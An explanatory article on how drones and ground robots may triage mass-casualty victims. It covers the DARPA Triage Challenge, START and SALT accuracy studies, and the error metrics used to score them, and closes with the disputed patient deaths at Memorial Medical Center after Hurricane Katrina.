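# Triage by Autonomous Rescue and Medical Robots in Mass-Casualty Events

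## What triage is and what changes when a robot does it

Triage is the quick sorting of injured people by how urgently they need medical care. Medics use it in a mass-casualty incident, an event such as an earthquake, bombing or train crash that leaves more casualties than the responders present can treat at once. Engineers now build drones and ground robots that can do part of this sorting. The machines search the scene, estimate each casualty's condition from a distance and send medics a list of whom to reach first.

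The November 2026 final of a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, shows how this may look. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the setting as an open-air market just after a simulated tornado, with 54 casualties. Some were inside collapsed buildings and basements, some sat slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or walked about asking for help. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), drones went in first, and medics could not enter until ten minutes later. The medics then carried a handheld display that showed each casualty's location and whether the case was labeled urgent or non-urgent.

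### Why medics sort, and into what

Doctors in a trauma hospital seldom practise triage in any serious way, because every patient gets whatever the hospital has. Frykberg (2002) writes in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* that when casualties exceed the means to treat them, the aim changes from the greatest good for each patient to the greatest good for the greatest number. Most survivors of a disaster are not in danger of dying. In the ten bombings, or groups of bombings, that Frykberg tabulates, 294 of 1,880 survivors (16%) had critical injuries. Medics must find that minority in time, and the search takes longer when there are more casualties.

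Frykberg lists four standard triage categories, and most field schemes add one for the dead. Medics usually mark them with coloured tags.

| Category | Usual colour | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | Needs treatment now | Blocked airway, heavy external bleeding, open chest wound |
| Delayed | Yellow | Needs treatment but can wait | Open fracture of an arm or leg, soft tissue wound |
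| Minimal | Green | Needs little or no treatment | The "walking wounded" |
| Expectant | Grey, or black in some schemes | Alive, but unlikely to survive with the resources at hand | Severe head injury, deep burns over much of the body |
| Dead | Black | No signs of life | |

Protocols such as START and SALT turn these categories into a short series of checks that a medic can do at the casualty's side.

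The expectant category differs from the others because it depends on more than the casualty's condition. Frykberg argues that medics must decide what counts as expectant for each incident, based on the number and kind of casualties and the resources available. The same burns may put a person in the immediate category when an operating room is free nearby, and in the expectant category when forty others are waiting for two ambulances. Frykberg accepts that some people who might have lived will therefore go untreated. A machine cannot assign this category from camera or heart-rate data alone. It also needs information about what help is available, and someone must set in advance how scarce that help has to be before the machine classifies a person as expectant.

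Medics also sort casualties more than once. Primary triage is the first rapid pass at the scene. Secondary triage is a later, fuller reassessment, which matters because first impressions are often wrong and casualties get worse or better while they wait. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* cites earlier work in which hospital triage was right 63.3% of the time with a single triage point and 70.0% with two stages. Its own exercise in Heidelberg reached 75.4% with two stages. These figures come from different exercises, so they suggest that a second assessment helps but don't measure exactly how much.

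DARPA wants to use different machines in each stage of triage, according to its *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*. In primary triage, drones or ground robots would carry standoff sensors, which measure a casualty's condition from a distance, and would pick out the people a medic should examine first. In secondary triage, medics would place sensors on the casualties, and software would use the readings to predict who will need a life-saving intervention, a quick treatment that prevents imminent death, such as stopping severe bleeding or opening an airway.

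### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means that a medic or a machine gives a casualty a lower priority than the reference standard, and overtriage means giving a higher one. The reference standard is the answer the scorer treats as correct. In a drill, it is usually based on the injury in the actor's script. With real patients, researchers may use the outcome or an injury score. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, for example, defines a major trauma victim as a patient who scores above 15 on a standard injury scale.

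Suppose 20 people are hurt, four of them critically. A machine puts six people in the immediate category and the rest in lower categories.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: immediate | *a* = 3 | *b* = 3 | 6 |
| Label: anything lower | *c* = 1 | *d* = 13 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

*Calculating trauma triage precision* has a table of the same shape, for hospital patients who did or did not get a trauma team, and these formulas:

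undertriage rate = *c* / (*a* + *c*)

overtriage rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The undertriage rate is the share of critical casualties that triage missed, here one in four. The overtriage rate is the share of immediate labels given to people who did not need them, here three in six. Other researchers divide by different totals, which gives quite different rates for the same 20 casualties.

| Error | Divided by | Sum | Rate |
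|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage | Critical casualties | 1/4 | 25% |
| Undertriage | Everyone with a lower label | 1/14 | 7% |
| Undertriage | All casualties | 1/20 | 5% |
| Overtriage | Everyone with an immediate label | 3/6 | 50% |
| Overtriage | Casualties without critical injuries | 3/16 | 19% |
| Overtriage | All casualties | 3/20 | 15% |

Studies use all of these denominators. Field exercises tend to divide by all casualties, as in *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, a test of two triage tools with police, fire and ambulance crews. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, looked for undertriage among people who were not hospitalised or evacuated. That group was large and had mostly minor injuries, which helps explain their very low rate of 0.05%. The Norwegian researchers behind the two-tiered protocol avoided dividing overtriage by all patients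 without major injuries because their hospital treats about 3,400 people with minor injuries a year, and including them would make almost any overtriage rate look small.

The choice of denominator can decide whether a machine meets the limits for triage errors. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, a systematic review, cites 50% overtriage and 5% undertriage as acceptable limits. The machine in the example meets the undertriage limit if its undertriage rate is calculated over all casualties, but its rate is five times the limit if calculated over critical casualties only.

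Overall accuracy is even less informative. The example machine placed 16 of 20 people correctly, or 80%. A machine that never labelled anyone immediate would also get 16 of 20 right, but would leave all four critical casualties waiting. Crews using the Ten Second Triage Tool reached 80.3% accuracy. The comparison is loose because they were sorting into more than two categories, but the figure means little unless we know which casualties were sorted wrongly.

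### How each error costs lives

Undertriage makes a person who is bleeding to death wait behind people who are not. In ordinary times, hospitals accept a good deal of overtriage so that they miss almost nobody who needs urgent care. Frykberg puts the usual rate at about 50%. In a disaster, overtriage also does harm, because patients who don't need urgent care take up the beds, surgeons and attention that the few critical patients require.

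Frykberg's bombing data fit this account. Overtriage ran from 8% after the Guildford pub bombings of 1974 to 80% after the Beirut barracks bombing of 1983. Critical mortality, the share of critically injured survivors who later died, ran from zero in Guildford to 37% in Beirut. Across the ten entries, the two rates had a linear correlation of 0.92. Frykberg and Tepas had found the same pattern in an earlier review of 220 incidents.

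That line is uncertain, partly because some of its points are based on very few critical casualties, with one death among three at Cu Chi in Vietnam and one among four at the Old Bailey in London. Beirut and Cu Chi were also far from full medical care. Frykberg notes that in such places responders have to evacuate everybody, usually over long distances, which both raises overtriage and delays treatment. Distance may therefore explain some of the deaths that, from the graph, seem to result from bad sorting.

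*Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) tested the link with a computer model of casualties passing through trauma bays and operating rooms. In the model, more overtriage could accompany more deaths or fewer, depending on its cause. One plausible explanation is that medics who more readily label casualties critical waste some effort but also miss fewer critical casualties. The number of critical patients per available treatment place mattered more than overtriage in every scenario. A 2008 paper by Armstrong, Hammond, Hirshberg and Frykberg repeats the question in its title and adds "The Evidence Says 'Yes'".

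The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both accept that overtriage can kill when there are too few treatment places, which is by definition the case at the scene of a mass-casualty incident. A robot can label anybody "immediate" with almost no effort, but a medic then spends minutes walking over to check, and in the example above half of those trips are wasted.

### Finding, assessing, ranking and acting

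The term "triage robot" covers four jobs, and a machine may do any of them without the others.

Rescuers have to find casualties before they can triage them, a step that is easy to overlook because the usual error rates leave out people who were never found. In one run of the Ten Second Triage test, an ambulance group using the other triage tool never tagged or counted three of the 37 casualties. The researchers recorded those three in a separate column, "missed casualties", instead of counting them as undertriage. A drone that can look behind a wall or over a wide field may help most with this step, even if it has no medical software.

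Assessing a casualty means working out their condition, including whether they are breathing, how fast, where they are bleeding from, and whether they respond to a voice. A medic does much of this by hand. The rules of DARPA's contest barred any part of a system from touching a casualty, so the robots had to rely on instruments such as cameras, radar and microphones.

Ranking turns the assessments into priorities. A category is only a rough ranking. If six people are labelled immediate and there are two medics, somebody still has to choose whom to treat first. A machine that supplies an ordered list makes more of that decision than one that supplies only colour categories. It also takes on more of the problem of allocating scarce resources, which makes the expectant category so hard.

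Acting is the work that follows, either carrying casualties away or treating them. Thomas (2026), in *CASEVAC on the frontline*, describes MAUL, a Ukrainian ground robot that evacuates the wounded. Robots that treat casualties are further off. Peck (2026), in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, reports that DARPA is looking for machines that could drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs. DARPA's *Surgical* competition offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that help with trauma surgery and might eventually perform it alone.

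Kimberly Elenberg, whose team at Carnegie Mellon University entered the triage contest, described a similar purpose for its robots, which leave treatment to the responders. In eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*, she speaks of locating people, assessing who is most at risk and working out how responders can reach them.

Separating the jobs also makes failures easier to trace. If a robot reports too few urgent casualties, it may have searched badly or judged badly, and each problem needs a different fix. DARPA scored the jobs separately for this reason. In its rapid triage test, it gave teams the casualties' positions beforehand so that a poor search could not lower the score for judgment.

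### Who steers and who decides

The word "autonomous" also causes confusion, because it can describe how a robot navigates or how it triages, and a robot can be autonomous in one without the other. Autonomous navigation means the robot steers itself, unlike teleoperation, where a person drives it. Autonomous triage means the robot assigns the triage category without a person confirming or correcting it.

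DARPA's rules treated triage and movement separately. Triage had to be autonomous on every course, so team members could not mark a casualty on an image, point the software to a region of interest, or approve a category before the system sent it. On some courses, though, a team could drive its robot by remote control, or have a person carry the sensors past the casualties without using a robot at all, and the triage still counted as fully autonomous. Movement can also be autonomous when triage is not, as when a drone flies its own search pattern while a medic watches the video and makes every medical judgment.

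For the casualty, autonomy in triage matters more than autonomy in navigation. A navigation fault may delay help or cause a collision, but a triage fault can send medics to the wrong person while everything appears to be working. The harm depends on how the medics use the label. DARPA describes the machines' output as decision support for medics, who then examine the casualty themselves. This protects a person wrongly labelled immediate, because a medic soon arrives and sees the mistake. It does much less for a person wrongly labelled non-urgent, because medics may not check them for some time.

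### Three questions for any triage machine

The makers of a triage robot must decide before a disaster how it will rank casualties, including people who are alive but unlikely to survive. A medic can bend a protocol at the scene, but the robot follows what its makers built or trained into it, so a bad choice is repeated wherever the software runs.

Designers of triage robots have to decide when a person's assessment should override the machine's. A medic kneeling beside a casualty can feel a pulse that a drone's camera cannot detect. But the medic may be tired or out of reach, or may have seen only three of the 54 casualties. Always deferring to the human is a simple rule, but it discards anything that only the machine detected.

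Violante points out that real disasters do not allow the kind of study one can do in a laboratory. Before use, developers therefore test the robots on actors, manikins and simulations, with a script as the reference standard. Such tests can establish that a machine recognises a staged wound. It is harder to establish whether the machine would serve its purpose of getting medics to more of the people they can still save.

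## How START and SALT sort casualties, and how accurately

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is the most widely used protocol for primary triage. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 1983, when the fire department of Newport Beach, California, and a local hospital introduced it. SALT (sort, assess, life-saving interventions, treatment and/or transport) is an American protocol that a committee put together in 2008 from parts of START and competing protocols. The two differ mainly in how much they leave to the medic's judgment.

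### START

The medic first tells everyone who can walk to go to a chosen spot. These people get a green tag, for minor injuries. The medic then goes to each remaining casualty and makes up to four checks, stopping as soon as one check determines the category.

1. Breathing. If the casualty is not breathing, the medic repositions the head to open the airway. Someone who still does not breathe gets a black tag, for dead. Someone who starts to breathe is immediate.
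2. Breathing rate. More than 30 breaths a minute means immediate.
3. Perfusion, or whether enough blood is reaching the body's tissues. The medic feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses on a fingernail and times how long the colour takes to return (capillary refill). If there is no pulse, or the colour takes more than two seconds, the medic controls any bleeding and tags the casualty immediate.
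4. Mental status. A casualty who cannot follow a simple command is immediate. One who can is delayed.

Sorting takes under 60 seconds per casualty, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022).

The usual START chart separates casualties who take fewer than 30 breaths per minute from those who take more, but gives no rule for exactly 30. Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015) counted 30 as too fast in *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*. Capillary refill is impossible to see in the dark and misleading in a cold patient, so a modified START uses only the wrist pulse to check circulation. A drone cannot carry out START as written because feeling for a pulse and opening an airway both require hands.

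How START sorts casualties does not depend on how many ambulances are available. Anyone who is breathing and badly hurt is immediate, however poor their chances. Only people who do not breathe after their airway is opened go into the black category, though some writers call it "expectant".

### SALT

*Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) explains why the committee wrote SALT. US emergency services used different protocols from one district to the next, which caused problems when they responded to a large disaster together. The committee compared nine existing systems and judged that none had been validated well enough to adopt nationally. CareFlight had the best support, but researchers had tried it only on ordinary emergency patients.

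SALT starts with a group sort, in which the medic calls out two commands. People who can walk go to a set place, and the medic assesses them last. Those who stay but can wave or move with evident purpose are assessed second. The medic goes first to anyone who lies still or has an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding. The committee added the bleeding rule because someone with a severed artery may still be able to wave for a minute or two. It accepted that deaf people and small children would sometimes be placed by mistake in the group assessed first.

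SALT's group sort determines only the order in which casualties are assessed. In START, a person who walks away is classed as green without further assessment, whereas in SALT someone still has to examine them. The committee that developed SALT had heard the complaint that some of the walking wounded have serious injuries.

At each casualty's side, the medic begins with any life-saving intervention that is needed. The list is short: controlling major bleeding, opening the airway (with two rescue breaths for a child), releasing air trapped under pressure in the chest, and injecting an antidote after a chemical attack. The medic does these only if they are quick, the supplies are at hand and the medic has the training. The tag comes afterwards. A casualty who is not breathing is dead. For the rest, the chart in the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* has four questions:

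- Does the casualty obey commands or make purposeful movements?
- Is there a peripheral pulse, such as one at the wrist?
- Is the casualty free of respiratory distress?
- Is major bleeding under control?

If every answer is yes, the casualty is classed as minimal when the injuries are minor and delayed when they are not. If any answer is no, the medic must decide whether the casualty is likely to survive given current resources. Casualties who are likely to survive are classed as immediate, and the rest are classed as expectant and given a grey tag.

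None of these SALT steps uses a number, so the medic has to judge what counts as "respiratory distress", "minor" and "likely to survive". That suits an experienced paramedic, but an engineer automating SALT has to define these terms, which the committee left open.

### One casualty, two tags

Suppose a 70-year-old man has deep burns over most of his body. He is breathing 36 times a minute and has a pulse at the wrist. He groans but does not respond to commands or move purposefully.

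A medic using START finds that the burned patient cannot walk and is breathing more than 30 times a minute. The medic classifies him as immediate and moves on, without checking his pulse or mental state or considering his burns.

A medic using SALT reaches him early because he did not wave. He has no bleeding to stop and his airway is open. He does not follow commands and is probably in respiratory distress, and either finding requires the medic to judge whether he is likely to survive with the resources available. If burn beds and ambulances are scarce, the medic will probably decide he is not and classify him as expectant.

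To help hospitals make this last judgment, the Minnesota Department of Health publishes a table of burn survival by age and share of the body burned, with ten points added for injury from inhaled smoke. In that table, "expectant" means a survival chance below 10% even with unlimited, aggressive treatment. This cut-off is clear but narrower than SALT's definition, because it covers only people whom no amount of care is likely to save. Patients the table rates "medium" are harder to judge. They should do well after several operations and at least two weeks in hospital, but if those operations are not available, SALT allows the medic to tag them expectant too. SALT gives no figure for how scarce the operations have to be.

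Lerner and colleagues knew this would be hard on first responders. A medic unwilling to make the judgment can tag such patients immediate and leave them for someone more senior, in which case they get the same tag under START and SALT. The committee also wanted medics to recheck people with grey tags as help arrived. Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* gives a practical reason for the extra grey tag, which is that a passer-by who sees a black-tagged person breathing will be confused.

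SALT can also give a casualty a higher priority than START does. A woman might have a severed leg artery, but a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, her pulse is good and her head is clear. The answers to SALT's four questions are all yes, and SALT classes her as delayed. If she had hopped to the assembly point before anyone treated her, START would tag her green.

### How well responders apply the protocols

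Lerner and colleagues complained that medicine had no agreed way to measure whether a triage decision was correct. Studies can judge decisions against a reference standard set by experts, which tests whether responders use the protocol as experts would, or against one based on patients' outcomes, which tests whether the protocol identifies the people who need urgent care. A protocol can do well on one test and badly on the other.

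Franc and colleagues' meta-analysis of START included 32 studies, most of them simulations, most often with actors in make-up. In the 24 studies with usable totals, responders chose the right category for 73% of casualties (95% confidence interval 67% to 78%). Responders overtriaged 14% of all casualties and undertriaged 10%. Accuracy was 87% for green, 85% for black, 80% for red and 66% for yellow.

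Accuracy in the individual studies behind this average ranged from 27% to 99%. The reference standards were also weak. Twenty-two of the studies did not report theirs, and most of the others relied on expert opinion, sometimes perhaps that of the people running the study. For SALT, Franc and colleagues cite recent studies with accuracy between 52% and 79%, but these are too few and their results too mixed to show whether responders apply START or SALT more accurately.

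Written exercises produce some of the highest scores. Wisnesky and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Badiali and colleagues in Italy, in which 400 non-professional first responders sorted 30 written cases. Those who had just received brief START training got 94% right, compared with 60% for those without it. Arshad and colleagues tested 1,457 New York firefighters and paramedics on computer cases. Crews using ordinary START scored 87%, and crews using a version with an extra orange category, between red and yellow, scored 91%. Responders in these tests don't have to find a pulse on a distressed patient, and Lerner and colleagues doubted that scores on written tests predict much about performance in the field.

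Drills with actors are closer to the real task, and accuracy in them depends a good deal on who does the tagging. In a large German exercise that Wisnesky and colleagues include, paramedics tagged 81.5% of casualties correctly. Fire brigade paramedics made errors in 12% of cases and paramedics from other services in 39%, though the numbers in that comparison were small.

Some parts of SALT triage are easy even for beginners. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Performance*, 264 of 282 responders and trainees gave the walk and wave commands properly, although perhaps only a third had ever trained in SALT.

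### How well the categories match patients' needs

Bhalla and colleagues compared START and SALT directly. They applied both protocols to ambulance crews' and triage nurses' notes on 100 patients from a trauma centre in Akron, Ohio, then checked the results against what happened to each patient in hospital. A patient counted as immediate if they had surgery, a blood transfusion, a chest tube or a blood-vessel procedure within 12 hours, and as minor if they never needed any of these.

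| | START | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 55 | 65 |
| Overtriage | 12 | 5 |
| Undertriage | 33 | 30 |
| Immediate patients identified, of 29 | 4 | 6 |

SALT was more accurate than START, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Both performed poorly. Sixty of the 100 patients belonged in the minor (green) category, so tagging every patient green would have been more accurate than using START. Both protocols missed most of the patients who soon had a major procedure.

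The reference standard explains part of this. It counts a patient who walks and talks at the roadside but has surgery ten hours later as immediate, though a medic with only a minute to assess that person would probably miss it. The records also lacked detail, so the researchers used blood pressure in place of a pulse check and judged from notes whether injuries were minor.

START appears more accurate in larger sets of records. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a systematic review and guideline update, includes Malik's 2020 comparison of ten triage tools on 195,709 trauma patients. Among those aged 16 to 64, START scored 0.80 for predicting death, and no other tool scored higher. This score means that, given one patient who died and one who lived, START ranked the one who died as more urgent about 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues (2022) also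 pooled trauma registers in *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* and found START and CareFlight more accurate than Triage Sieve, which relies on breathing and circulation but not mental status.

Predicting death is an imperfect test of triage, though. Triage is meant to find the patients whom prompt treatment can save, and some of those who died would have died regardless of treatment.

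### A real train crash

Evidence from actual disasters is scarce. In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) studied a head-on collision between a commuter train and a freight train in Placentia, California, on 23 April 2002 (their abstract gives the year as 2003). Crews were already gathering less than two miles away for a mass-casualty drill due to start an hour later. Paramedics at the scene sorted the victims with START.

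The researchers traced 148 patients across 14 hospitals. They counted a patient as truly red if, within six hours, an immediate threat to life required treatment such as a blood transfusion, help with breathing or an operation on an internal injury. Of the others, they counted those who stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours as truly yellow and the rest as truly green.

| Tag at the scene | Truly red | Truly yellow | Truly green | Total |
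|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| Yellow | 0 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| Green | 0 | 3 | 55 | 58 |
| Total | 2 | 26 | 120 | 148 |

Only 66 tags (45%) were correct. Three patients were tagged too low and 79 too high. Of the 22 red tags, 20 went to people who did not meet the standard for red.

Most of the errors gave patients too high a tag, which is safer than too low a tag. Both critical patients had red tags, although both later died. The three people tagged too low stayed in hospital but needed no demanding treatment. Patients with red tags reached hospital after a median of 1.3 hours, about an hour before the others, so the sorting changed who left first.

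It is hard to tell how much of this is due to START itself. According to the notes, seven people with yellow or red tags were walking at the scene, though START tags anyone who can walk green. Crews treated people strapped to backboards as unable to walk, and seem to have tagged some conscious people red because they could not remember the crash. *Presence of undertriage and overtriage in simple triage and rapid* (2017) also suggests that crews depart from START's rules. It checked ambulance crews' START tags against chart review and found that 71% matched. Every patient whom the crews had tagged two categories too high was able to walk. The crews may have seen worrying signs that START has no step for.

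Challen and Walter applied three triage systems to the records of 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings. Wisnesky and colleagues report that all three performed identically, with the top priority category capturing half of the critically injured. Missing data hampered that work. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* covers 105 patients who reached one emergency department within a day of an earthquake. START, applied to their records afterwards, correctly identified 82% of the patients the department discharged, but only 55% of those it did not.

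Lerner and colleagues describe two more comparisons. Garner and colleagues applied START to the records of 1,144 trauma patients, and Wallis and Carley scored injured children as they arrived at a South African emergency department. Together with the results from the Akron and Placentia patients, these give four estimates of how many critical patients START would tag immediate.

| Study | Patients | What made a patient critical | Share START put in immediate |
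|---|---|---|---|
| Garner and colleagues | 1,144 trauma patients | Urgent life-saving treatment | 85% |
| Wallis and Carley | Injured children over 8 | Injury score above 15 | 31% |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 100 trauma patients | Major procedure within 12 hours | 14% (4 of 29) |
| Kahn and colleagues | 148 train crash victims | Life-saving treatment within six hours | 100% (2 of 2) |

The same checks therefore identify anywhere from a seventh of critical patients to all of them, partly because the studies differed in their patients and in how they defined "critical". The 100% result comes from only two patients, and its confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. Anyone who claims that a robot triages better than START should say which definition of "critical" they used.

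### Simpler methods

British and American specialists have recently moved towards fewer checks. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* gives the British reasons. Casualties with heavy bleeding or a blocked airway are unlikely to survive without treatment within minutes, and measuring breathing and heart rates uses up that time. The measurements can also mislead. After the Paris attacks of 2015, people with penetrating wounds to the trunk tended to get too low a priority, while those with limb wounds that pressure could have controlled tended to get too high a priority. Older tools also treat casualties who are not breathing as beyond help, although a responder could revive some of them.

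NHS England's Ten Second Triage therefore requires no measurements, not even a wrist pulse. The responder checks whether the casualty is walking, talking and breathing, stopping to control severe bleeding or open the airway. Police officers and firefighters can use it, which matters when ambulance crews cannot yet enter a scene because an attacker may still be there.

In the field test with 37 casualties, ten responders took 25 minutes with the older NHS tool, which relies on measurements, while groups using Ten Second Triage took five to eight minutes. With the older tool, the last of the 11 casualties who needed a life-saving intervention received it after 23 minutes. With Ten Second Triage, the times listed for each run range from three to seven minutes, although the paper's text gives an average of about eight. The older tool was 79% accurate, about the same as the new one.

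The tool's name somewhat overstates its speed, because ten seconds is the total time divided by the number of casualties, with at least ten people working at once. In the ten-person runs, each responder spent about 100 seconds per casualty, including walking and treatment. The older tool was used on its own in only one run, which came first, and later groups had the chance to get used to the scene. Its users also had 15 minutes of training, compared with 30 for the new tool. These problems probably don't explain all of the threefold difference in speed, but they may have affected its exact size.

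US military medicine has gone further and given up the fixed series of checks. In *Triage in Action*, Remley and colleagues (2025) reviewed military mass-casualty events and found that responders did not use coloured tags and five-category algorithms in 93% of them. Responders mostly split people into urgent and non-urgent. Remley and colleagues support a two-pass method. On the first pass, responders look for massive bleeding, then airway, breathing and circulation problems, and treat whatever is about to kill someone. The US military's battlefield care guidelines (CoTCCC, *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*) define an urgent casualty at this stage as one who is "dying now". On the slower second pass, responders sort people into urgent, priority and routine, to match the order of evacuation.

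The 93% figure is good evidence that soldiers find the formal tools impractical, but it doesn't show that more casualties survived because soldiers didn't use them. That would require comparing outcomes with and without the tools, and the review's summary doesn't include such a comparison.

### The case for a fixed protocol

Franc and colleagues conclude that START is too inaccurate to be a reliable disaster tool and that a better one is urgently needed. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that it may be best to use neither START nor SALT. Both conclusions are reasonable given the numbers, but they leave open what a medic should do instead.

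The Italian trial is the best evidence for START. Its untrained group used their own judgment, and in 6,000 paper cases their errors would have led to 458 preventable deaths, against 91 in the START group. Those were novices, and an experienced trauma surgeon may well do better without a flowchart, but trauma surgeons are seldom the first people at a disaster. Wisnesky and colleagues also list a thesis by Crews on real incidents and full-scale exercises, in which training given just before the task raised START accuracy from 42% to 73%. People can therefore learn to use START better shortly before they need it, an advantage that accuracy tables do not show.

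Kahn and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity and specificity, and no higher, because they thought a more accurate system would be too complicated to use in a disaster. A shared protocol lets crews from different towns understand each other's tags, which was the main reason for writing SALT. It also lets researchers trace mistakes. Without START's written rule about walking, the Placentia researchers could not have identified the red tags on walking people as errors.

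Moving the flowchart onto a screen has not helped much so far. In one hospital trial that Franc and colleagues cite, an electronic version of the Canadian scale for routine triage raised accuracy from 75% to 93%. But in two mass-casualty exercises, by Bolduc and colleagues and by Buono and colleagues, electronic triage was no more accurate than paper. Software that follows START perfectly would prevent the mistakes with backboards and walking patients, but it would still tag the burned man immediate.

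Neither START nor SALT ranks people who share a tag. The Sacco Triage Method, an older system that Lerner and colleagues describe, tries to. It uses a computer to turn breathing rate, pulse rate and best motor response into a score, then sets the order of transport according to the available resources. Its creators estimated in simulations that it would save more people than START but take about 45 seconds per assessment instead of 30. However, the same panel of experts supplied the judgments used to build the method and to test it, and the patients in the data had not been in mass-casualty incidents.

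## Memorial Medical Center after Hurricane Katrina, and the ethics of who goes first

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the staff of Memorial Medical Center had no protocol for deciding which patients to evacuate first. They improvised an order of priority on Tuesday and more or less reversed it on Wednesday. Mortuary workers later carried 45 bodies out of the building. Unlike in a bombing or a train crash, the patients were already in hospital and the scarce resource was transport. But like the makers of a triage machine, the staff had to decide how to rank people when some of them might not get help.

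### Two orders of evacuation

Sheri Fink (2009), a physician and reporter, reconstructed the events from interviews and documents. She was not at the hospital, so much of her account comes from what people remembered or told investigators.

Katrina struck on Monday, August 29. Memorial had 187 patients of its own. Another 52, many of them bedbound, were on the seventh floor, where a separate company, LifeCare, ran a unit for people who needed long-term intensive care. Floodwater reached the hospital on Tuesday. Its 246-page emergency plan gave no guidance on a complete power failure or on evacuating through flooded streets.

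At a meeting that day, the doctors agreed that newborns in intensive care, pregnant women and critically ill adults should leave first, because the heat endangered them most. Richard Deichmann, who headed the medical department, then suggested that patients with do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders should go last. A DNR order means only that staff should not revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. Deichmann told Fink he believed that such patients had terminal or irreversible conditions and therefore the "least to lose". Another doctor assumed that people who had refused extraordinary measures would not want to be saved at the expense of others, though the orders contained no such instruction. LifeCare had no representative at the meeting. The doctors didn't consider the decision momentous, since they expected everyone to be out within hours.

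By Tuesday night about 130 of Memorial's own patients remained, along with all 52 of LifeCare's. The Coast Guard offered to take more after dark. The hospital declined because the helipad had little lighting and no guard rail, and the staff needed rest.

The backup generators failed at about 2 a.m. on Wednesday. Ventilators ran on batteries for another half-hour, and several of the patients who depended on them died before helicopters could take them. That morning the staff sorted everyone left into three groups:

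- 1: patients in fairly good health who could sit up or walk, to leave first
- 2: sicker patients who needed more help
- 3: patients whom doctors judged very ill, and those with DNR orders, to leave last

Anna Pou, a cancer surgeon, and several nurses read the charts in dim light and assigned the numbers, which a nurse taped to the patients' chests. Pou and her colleagues had little or no training in triage. She later called the method "reverse triage" and explained in written answers, reported in *Dr. Pou and the Hurricane* (Okie, 2008), that the sickest patients went first until staff realised that help was not imminent, and that priority then passed to those with the best chance of survival.

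Category 3 included both people who were probably dying and people who merely had a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order on file. Vera LeBlanc, 82, was recovering from cancer surgery, and her chart had carried a DNR order through several hospital admissions over more than a decade. Doctors told her son he could not take her away, but he ignored them and carried her to an airboat he had helped bring. Another patient, Wilda McManus, also had a DNR order. Her daughter begged staff to cancel it, and says they told her no doctor was available to do it.

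A patient's triage number also affected treatment. Staff kept washing and fanning category 3 patients and giving them water, but they limited most drips and oxygen. The category was meant for patients with a poor chance of survival, and limiting their treatment could lower that chance further.

### The deaths and the investigation

Helicopters and boats arrived in large numbers on Thursday, September 1. Nine LifeCare patients were still on the seventh floor, all alive that morning. By the afternoon, Memorial's pathologist had listed all nine as dead. Laboratory tests later found morphine in all nine bodies and midazolam, a sedative, in seven. Fink concludes that staff injected at least 17 patients across the hospital with one or both drugs.

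One of the nine was Emmett Everett, a 61-year-old paraplegic who was waiting for bowel surgery. He had no DNR order, but staff had put him in category 3. He fed himself breakfast that Thursday and asked a LifeCare administrator whether they were "ready to rock and roll". The administrator later told investigators that a group of staff had decided Everett, who weighed 380 pounds, was too heavy to carry down the stairs and pass through the hole in a wall that led to the helipad. Several people who ran the transport told Fink they would have found a way to move him, but nobody had told them he was there. That evening four men pushed Rodney Scott, who weighed over 300 pounds and also could not walk, onto a Coast Guard helicopter.

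Nobody has established in court who, if anyone, caused the nine deaths. The main claims and decisions have very different standing.

| Source | Position | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| LifeCare employees | Pou told one that there was a decision to give lethal doses | Allegation, which Pou's lawyer disputes |
| Attorney general Charles Foti, July 2006 | Pou and two nurses killed four patients | Allegation, made on arresting them |
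| Pou, 2007 | She gave the drugs to relieve suffering, knowing that they might hasten death, and did not intend to kill | Her own account |
| Outside experts | Several called most or all nine deaths homicides; one called every cause undetermined | Expert opinion |
| Coroner, February 2007 | He could not tell natural death from homicide | Official ruling |
| Grand jury, July 24, 2007 | No indictment of Pou | Official decision |

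The nurses had received immunity in exchange for their testimony, according to the Louisiana Supreme Court in *In re A Matter Under Investigation* (FindLaw). The court also gave a lower count of 34 reported deaths at the hospital.

The grand jury decided only whether to charge Pou. It heard from the coroner but from none of his forensic experts, and the coroner later told Fink he had privately concluded that four of the nine deaths were homicides. But the bodies had lain in the heat for ten days, which made the drug levels hard to interpret. Timothy Quill, a palliative care specialist, told Okie that the levels were comparable to those in ordinary palliative care, although many of the patients had never taken such drugs before. The investigators' files might settle some of this, but in 2012 the state's high court ruled four to three that they could stay secret (Claims Journal, 2012).

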